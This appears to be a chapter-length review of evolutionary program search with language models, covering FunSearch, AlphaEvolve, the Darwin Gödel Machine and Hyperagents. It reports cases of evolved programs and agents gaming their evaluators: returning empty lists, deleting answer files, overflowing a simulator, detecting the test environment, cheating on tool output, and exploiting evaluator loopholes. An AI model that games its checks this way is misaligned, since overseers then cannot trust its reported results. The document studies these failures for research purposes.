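In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman and colleagues used a language model to write program variants and MAP-Elites to store them. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), the model was trained on code changes paired with commit messages, which are programmers' short descriptions of their edits. To mutate a program, the system picked a message at random from a fixed list of generic ones, and the model wrote a matching change.

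The search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which built a walking robot for a simulated world called Sodarace. The original model's training data contained no such programs. Lehman and colleagues then used the archive to train a new model that could design a suitable walker for a given terrain. An archive can supply training data where none existed, but any overrated elites in it also become training examples for the next model.

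Language models are also used for part of the work of judging which behaviours are worth exploring. A distance formula measures how much two behaviours differ but not whether the difference is interesting, so the robots outside the maze could keep counting as novel forever. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a model trained on large amounts of human writing to stand in for human judgements of what is interesting, and so steer a learning agent towards tasks that are both learnable and worth learning.

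*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) applies the idea to an archive of tasks written as code. It generates each new task using a few related tasks from the archive as a guide. It later retrieves the most similar archived tasks and asks a model whether the new one is interesting, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. The separate check is useful because the whole archive doesn't fit in the prompt, and because models are often better at judging solutions than at producing good ones. But if the model consistently overrates one kind of task, repeating the check won't help, and the archive will fill with tasks of that kind.

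Recent systems built from language-model agents often keep an archive but don't organise it as a grid. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperagents* that their self-modifying agents made little or no progress without open-ended exploration, which suggests that stepping stones still matter when the variants are whole agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to rewrite the code of optimisation algorithms and stores every version in a tree. Any version that runs can become a parent, but those that score well and have few children are more likely to be chosen.

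The tree keeps every version, so a lucky score can't push out a better program, but a version with a lucky score can still produce more than its share of offspring. During the search, Yu and colleagues score each version after a short training period and five test runs. They use these scores to choose the final version, but report its result from a separate evaluation in which they train it for four times as long and test it ten times.

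## Evolving programs with language models: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, are the best-known systems that evolve programs with a language model. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, evolves one short Python function inside an otherwise fixed program. It found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to place as many points as possible in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line.

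FunSearch evolves programs that build a mathematical object instead of editing the object directly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) explains why this helps with the problem of drawing as many edges as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. An ordinary search adds or removes one edge at a time and can get stuck on any of a huge number of irregular, mediocre graphs. The best graph is highly regular and a short program can build it, so a search through short programs is more likely to find it. Each candidate takes far more computation because a language model has to write it, but the search often needs thousands of times fewer candidates.

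AlphaEvolve extends this method to larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, needed millions of model outputs and had to finish each evaluation within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of outputs, and can spend hours on one evaluation across many machines. Stronger language models also improve AlphaEvolve's results, but they did not improve FunSearch's.

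### What the user supplies

The user writes an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the blocks of code that the model may change with special comments. The code outside those blocks stays as the user wrote it. For the sorting example, the file might look like this:

```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def sort_numbers(xs):
    ...          # program A: swap neighbours until in order
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

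def evaluate():
    for xs in TEST_LISTS:
        if sort_numbers(xs) != correct_answer(xs):
            return {"lists_per_second": 0}
    return {"lists_per_second": speed(sort_numbers, TEST_LISTS)}
```

The starting program must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator can return several scores, and AlphaEvolve tries to maximise all of them. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improve the result even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that excel on different scores give the model more varied examples to work from.

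### One candidate, step by step

The white paper illustrates the cycle with a small image classifier. AlphaEvolve first draws a parent program from its database, here a neural network with an accuracy of 0.862 and an average score of 0.624. It also draws an earlier program, with an average score of 0.513, for more ideas. The prompt contains both programs' code and scores, instructions for writing edits, and a request for a new idea.

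A Gemini model then replies. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. In the example, the model writes that the network is too small and proposes two edits in the form of a diff. One expands the network from three blocks of layers to six. The other replaces the training algorithm with a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, to reduce overfitting.

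AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent and sends the child to the evaluator. Because a full evaluation may take around 100 hours of computing, the user can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, so that a program that crashes or does badly on a small test never reaches the harder ones.

Finally, the child competes for a place in the database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes this step as a filter that admits only correct, high-ranking programs. The database combines MAP-Elites with an island model, in which several populations evolve separately and periodically exchange high scorers. A stored child can become a parent or appear as an example in later prompts.

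The white paper only outlines parent selection, but *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rule for an open system with a similar database. When refining good programs, the system selects the program ranked r on its island as a parent with probability proportional to 1/r. Among twenty programs, it chooses the top one about 28% of the time, however high its score. Under roulette-wheel selection, the buggy sorting program with a score of 5,000 was chosen 72% of the time. Ranking therefore limits the influence of one inflated score, although it still puts that program first.

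### The main results

| Task | Baseline | AlphaEvolve's result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | exact algebra |
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centres | rule already in use | recovers 0.7% of computing resources | recent workloads, then measurements after deployment |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini training | rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average | input sizes kept out of the search |
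| FlashAttention, a core step in language models | code optimised by a compiler | 32% faster | random inputs, then expert review |

The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. The reduction compounds on larger matrices, because each entry of the 4×4 matrix can itself be a matrix that is multiplied the same way. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices uses the method at five levels and takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

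AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, starting from a standard program based on gradient descent. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the coefficients to the nearest whole or half number, so only exact methods counted. Anyone can verify the final method by multiplying out the algebra, without knowing how it was found. Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 matrix sizes. They note that other known methods use fewer than 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices but do not work recursively on larger ones.

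The data-centre result is a short formula that ranks the machines on which a new job could run:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms penalise imbalance, so the rule avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors sit idle. A machine scores −3 if the job would take half of each, and −5.25 if it would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory.

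Google's engineers scored candidate formulas in a simulator, tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. The formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad formula could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine too small for it.

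The Gemini result concerns a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices in tiles, and the evolved rule chooses the tile size. The search timed candidate rules on real chips, using half of the matrix sizes that engineers had collected from users and leaving the other half for testing. The new rule cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It cannot make the answers wrong, because tile size affects only speed.

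The FlashAttention search had no such protection, because it edited the code that performs the calculation. AlphaEvolve compared every variant with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google measured these engineering gains on its own systems, whereas outsiders can check the mathematical results.

Novikov and colleagues also tested whether evolution was necessary by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier variants. On two mathematical tasks, this did clearly worse than the full system with the same computing budget. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened the results.

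### Search mode and generalizer mode

AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%, according to its white paper. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, later extended the tests to 67 problems and published the failures too.

In search mode, each variant is a program that looks for a good object, such as a dense packing of circles, within a fixed time (100 seconds, for example). It starts from the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick attempts. Early variants tend to make large improvements to poor objects, while later ones make fine adjustments to good ones. Several programs may have built the final object in sequence, so the last program might not find it from scratch.

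In generalizer mode, the program has to produce a good object for any problem size n, and the evaluator averages the program's results over many values of n. This is harder, but it can reveal a general pattern. Georgiev and colleagues got better generalization when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions only for small values of n.

One of the generalizer problems is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a finite geometry based on a prime number p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The two largest terms were already known, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller terms.

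A high score over many primes does not prove a formula for all of them. The researchers therefore gave the construction to Deep Think, another Google system, which wrote a proof and a formula for the number of points. The researchers compared the formula with actual counts. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and did not give an exact formula to compare with counts, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

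Human advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. On a related problem, it found only weak constructions until the researchers told it what size was possible, and then it found much smaller ones. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts in a problem always got better results than other users. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

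### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 runs that used a cheap language model with 20 that used an expensive one, on a problem that is fairly easy for AlphaEvolve. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls, so if the prompts and replies were of similar length, its runs cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. Many cheap runs beat the best published result for a few dollars.

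The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. But expensive models alone sometimes gave worse results than a mix that included a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's weaker programs made the population more varied. The model's price matters less when evaluation takes a lot of compute, because every extra call produces another program to test.

### Open systems and the cloud service

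AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and several open systems now use the same approach. OpenEvolve, which Sharma released in 2025, has a MAP-Elites-style archive and often serves as a baseline. ShinkaEvolve, by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, rejects variants that are too similar to earlier ones and learns during a run which language models to call. CodeEvolve evolves its prompts alongside its programs and scores each prompt by the best program it has produced.

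Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, but the runs were not otherwise comparable. One version of CodeEvolve used Gemini 2.5 models, which are newer than those in the AlphaEvolve white paper. In their comparison with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which used the same models and budgets, CodeEvolve found the best solution on 6 of the 9 problems.

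The details of the search rule may not matter much. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues of 30 fixed search strategies. None reliably beat a simple baseline, and OpenEvolve's full method came last. AgentDiscover replaces the fixed rule with a coding agent that decides which earlier programs to consult and what to try next. Its developers report better scores at lower cost than earlier systems.

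Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview in December 2025. Beyer (2026) announced its release to all cloud customers on 9 July 2026 in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud asks users for starting code that already works and advises against using the service for problems such as linear programming, where existing methods give exact answers.

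According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, Google's service chooses parent programs, generates variants and stores them, while the customer's software collects each variant, runs the evaluator and sends back the scores. An experiment can produce up to 100,000 programs and last up to seven days. The default model depends on when the experiment was created, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash before 30 June 2026 to Gemini 4 Argon from 26 October, so anyone repeating an old experiment has to specify the model.

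### How much comes from new algorithms?

A higher score can come from a new algorithm or from better numerical settings in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. A language model classified every edit, and its labels mostly matched a human's on a sample of the edits.

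Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit. Structural changes to the algorithm were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.55 times as high. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

The researchers then tested how much tuning alone could achieve. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard optimisation method with just 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of the 15 cases compared. In one case, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

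This is good evidence that the later rounds of these runs were an inefficient way to tune numbers. The runs may still have found useful algorithms, because the tuning started from programs that evolution had already produced. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, whose matrix-multiplication search made both structural and numerical changes over 15 mutations. The difference between structural and numerical changes matters for claims that such systems invent algorithms, but it does not affect whether a mathematical construction is correct.

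Some gains also failed to carry over to new tests. Pelleriti and colleagues took the programs that had improved the public score in programming contests and ran them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose but its private rating fell by 1,610 points, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests.

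### The trust boundary

In AlphaEvolve, the model may edit the marked blocks but not the evaluator. This stops it from rewriting the scoring rule, but its results are still only as reliable as that rule. For matrix multiplication, the evaluator could require exactly what the researchers wanted, a correct method with fewer multiplications. The data-centre simulator only approximated real workloads, and the tests on selected primes checked only some of the cases the formula had to cover. Confidence in those two results depends on checks outside the search, the measurements after deployment and the proofs.

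A language model can also do part of the evaluation. AlphaEvolve lets users add model-written grades for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, and those grades can influence which programs survive. In the cloud service, the database records whatever scores the customer's software submits. Each submission needs a token, which is meant to stop two machines from scoring the same program and does not verify the score.

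Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than starting a run. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a mathematical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to discover the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Even experienced teams write evaluators with loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit some in theirs, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work were open to reward hacking.

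## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

AlphaEvolve rewrites programs, but the system that writes the edits stays the same for the whole run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the variants are coding agents that edit their own scaffolds, so a better agent may also be better at producing the next one. The name comes from the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

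### From proof to testing

A 2003 technical report, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with a set of axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its original code, its environment and a utility function that defines its goal. It also contains a proof searcher. As *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) explains, the searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that a rewrite would increase utility. Roughly, it has to prove that

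U(switch to the new code now) > U(keep the old code and go on searching),

where U is expected utility. The right-hand side already counts every better rewrite that a longer search might find. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that waiting is not worthwhile, and for this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The rewrite may even delete the proof searcher.

The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true and the utility function describes what people want. The machine also has to reject any change that it cannot prove beneficial, however useful the change would be.

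Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. It is much easier to add the tool and see whether the agent solves more tasks.

In the 1980s, Lenat's EURISKO already rewrote its own problem-solving rules without proofs, but according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who judged the results and removed bad rules by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead uses a coding benchmark to judge its changes. A benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only a sample of tasks and varies from run to run.

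### One iteration

The search starts with one simple agent built on a frozen language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which can only display or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, the system chooses a parent agent from the archive, finds a weakness in it, has it edit its own code and tests the result.

The choice of parent depends on the agent's score αᵢ, which is the share of tasks it solves, and on nᵢ, the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

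wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ),

and its probability of becoming a parent is pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ. The score part of the formula rises most steeply around 50%, while the children part favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score part | Children part | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
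| X | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 6% |
| Y | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 64% |
| Z | 50% | 3 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 30% |

The system picks Y more than twice as often as Z, although Z has the higher score. Roulette-wheel selection would pick Z most often, 45% of the time. The formula also limits the influence of an inflated score. An agent with a false score of 99% would get only about twice the weight of an agent with an accurate score of 50% and the same number of children. An agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent.

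A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses what went wrong on a task that the parent failed. It receives the parent's code, the log of the task, the parent's attempted fix, the benchmark's private tests and the test results. From these, o1 proposes one improvement meant to help with any software project and writes it as a GitHub issue (the format programmers use for bug reports and feature requests). The parent treats this issue as an ordinary coding task and changes its own code, which produces a child.

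The parent never sees the private tests, but o1's suggestion could carry information from them into the child's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of hard-coded answers. Agents did cheat in a separate experiment, which studied made-up tool output.

Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, running an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. A child first tries 10 tasks, to check whether it can still edit code, and then 50 more. It goes on to another 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. On the other benchmark, Polyglot, a child that solves over 40% of the first 10 tasks goes on to 50 more.

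A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents met this condition. The others had damaged themselves and could not have continued the search. The selection rule and the archive belong to the outer loop, a separate script in the code that Zhang and colleagues released. The agents do not edit this script.

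### What the search found

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, creating one new agent per iteration. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real issues in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the agents' code in both runs and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

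The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results had been independently reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, evolution raised the share of tasks solved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Most of the changes are ones a human programmer might make. The agent became able to view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest. It began to check its own patches and try again, up to three attempts in total, if a patch was empty or changed only test files. Later versions produced several solutions and asked a model to choose the best.

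Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, also reports that some low-scoring ancestors had features that led to large gains in their descendants.

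Zhang and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. Self-improvement mattered less than the archive. When the starting agent wrote every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so the agents' growing skill at editing accounts for at most 11 points of the gain.

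Both versions ran for the same number of iterations in that comparison, but the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench and the version without self-improvement about $10,000, so some of the difference in their scores may come from the extra computation. The paper also gives a single figure for each reduced version. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on the Polyglot subset, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that result was not due to chance.

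### Do the gains carry over?

To test whether the best SWE-bench agent had learned only the quirks of its benchmark or its model, Zhang and colleagues ran it with other models, without further evolution. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

The best Polyglot agent transferred less well. Its score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper presents these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains this small could easily be noise. The small gains may mean that the search had mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

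Testing agents on a benchmark they had not evolved on also gave mixed results. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only slightly above the starting agent's 20.0%. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages.

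### How far to trust the scores

The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark. The search picked this agent for its high score on those 50 tasks, so the score probably includes some luck. The agent's ancestors had also changed their code in response to failures on the same tasks.

But 50 tasks is a small sample. If an agent can solve 30.7% of the 225 tasks, its score on a random 50 of them has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. It will score 38% or higher about one time in seven, even without selection.

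The later *Hyperagents* experiments used the same 50 tasks and found a similar gap. Over five runs, Zhang and colleagues report a median of 34.0% on the subset and 26.7% on the full benchmark. However, their starting agent, which no search had selected, also dropped from 14.0% to 8.4%. The subset may therefore be easier for some agents than the rest of the benchmark. We cannot tell from the published figures how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from easier tasks, so 30.7% is the better estimate of what the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent can do. That is still more than twice its starting agent's 14.2%, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

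The SWE-bench result has other problems. All 200 tasks come from three software projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), although OpenHands scored about the same on them (51.0%) as on the whole benchmark (53.0%). Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had filtered, because all its tasks were supposed to be solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

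These flaws make 50.0% an unreliable measure of the agent's absolute ability. They affect the comparison with the starting agent less, because both agents used the same frozen model and faced the same tests. The age of the models is a bigger reason not to apply the numbers to current systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini are several generations old, and a newer model may need less help from its scaffold or may make better changes to it.

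### Choosing parents by their descendants

Robeyns and colleagues developed the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which also edits its own Python code, at about the same time. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far runs the next round, in which one sub-agent proposes an improvement based on earlier results and another implements it. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always builds on the highest-scoring agent imitates this approach. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead judges an agent by the combined performance of its clade (all its descendants), because a mediocre agent may still produce excellent ones. Its developers, who include Schmidhuber, proved that under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate the original Gödel machine. A real search has to estimate that value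 from the descendants produced so far.

### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis prompt is fixed, so agents can get better at carrying out suggestions but cannot change how the system comes up with them. The design also assumes an agent that solves more benchmark tasks will be better at editing itself. This is plausible for coding tasks, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, may not get better at rewriting its own code.

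In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues remove the fixed prompt. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can rewrite itself. Its first prompt is just an instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can read the results of earlier agents and the number of iterations remaining.

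The archive works as before, but the selection formula's midpoint is now the average score of the top three agents instead of a fixed 50%, so it rises as the archive improves. The agents cannot change the evaluator or, in the main experiments, the selection rule.

On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the original, even though it had no diagnosis prompt written for coding. The researchers then tried two tasks other than fixing code in a repository. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test, the agent had to write a new function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score on test tasks over five runs of 100 iterations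 each.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent never changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original system on both tasks. Their lead over the version with hand-adapted prompts was not statistically significant, so the results show only that editable procedures can replace this human work. On the robot test, hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

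The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The researchers point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that learned the format and accepted nearly every paper would score around 0.5. One agent during the search accepted 99% of papers and had an accuracy of 49%. The meta agent had written code to detect this kind of bias, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction.

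### Can an agent learn how to improve?

One experiment in *Hyperagents* tests whether a meta agent's skill carries over to a new kind of task. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs and had them produce agents that grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

To choose which hyperagents to transfer, they used a measure based on descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. The growth score of agent i is

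G(i) = average over its descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d,

where d is the number of generations between i and j. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.40 has two children, scoring 0.50 and 0.35, and a grandchild scoring 0.60. Its growth score is (0.10 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36)/3 = 0.034. The discount gives less credit for improvements that came many edits later.

The researchers then froze each meta agent, let it produce 50 new versions of the task agent and measured the gain in test accuracy from the first version to the best. The median gains were:

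| What they transferred | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain in a similar test. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the evolved meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. Its new code included a record of scores across generations and a memory file for conclusions and plans. One entry records that an earlier version had the best accuracy on paper review but rejected too many good papers, and includes a suggestion to combine its strict approach with the balance of a later version. *Hyperagents* suggests that features like these explain the transfer but does not test them separately.

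Part of the gain again comes from learning the answer format, because the initial grader also scored zero. The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a statistically significant difference. There is good evidence that transfer gives a head start on a new task, but not that improvement keeps compounding from one task to the next.

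The system also improved a strong existing grader, ProofAutoGrader, which is a prompt written by human experts. Accuracy on the full set of grading problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the improved grader gave more solutions partial or nearly full credit. The average size of the grading errors barely changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random selection. In every run, the agents wrote a version of a well-known method that adds a bonus to candidates the search has seldom tried. The average test score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

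Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator never changed. They counted iterations rather than compute. Evolved agents can call the model more often within an iteration, so comparisons at equal compute might come out differently. The robot experiments used one robot and two tasks. The paper-review score measures agreement with past conference decisions, some of which the model may have memorised, and does not measure the quality of a written review.

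## Evolved programs that exploit their evaluator

Evolved programs exploited flaws in their evaluators long before language models wrote the edits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 accounts of evolved programs that surprised the researchers who ran them. In many of these accounts, the program scored well without doing the task.

### Cases before language models

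Several of the accounts involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. It scores each variant by the number of tests the variant passes. In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

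In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without them the evaluator gave every program a perfect score. Most of the false scores therefore went to programs whose own code contained no exploit, so a reviewer who read only one of those programs would not have found the cause.

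In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the simulator to store. The value rolled over to zero, so the evaluator recorded a very gentle landing.

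Ofria was studying self-replicating programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, so the test selected for fast programs that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. After Ofria varied the inputs, programs could still pass by luck if they performed speed-raising tasks only some of the time.

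Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied exploits can be but not how common they are. In the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known recent case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced on 20 February 2025. It starts with a calculation written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Language models translate the calculation into a kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its chips, and an evolutionary search then tries to make the kernel faster.

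In the search described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025), a group of four language models proposes four new kernels each round. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and, if they match, measures the kernel's speed. The next prompt contains up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, to help the models identify what made the faster ones better. Successful kernels also go into an archive that supplies examples for other tasks.

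In this design, a kernel that passed the correctness check by a trick could have a lot of influence. It would appear in the prompt as the fastest correct kernel, and it could spread from the archive to tasks where the trick had never been tried.

The claimed results came from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch calculations. The system produced kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those. For a few operations, the paper reported speed-ups of 50 times or more. The announcement gave these extreme results more prominence, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted its claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x".

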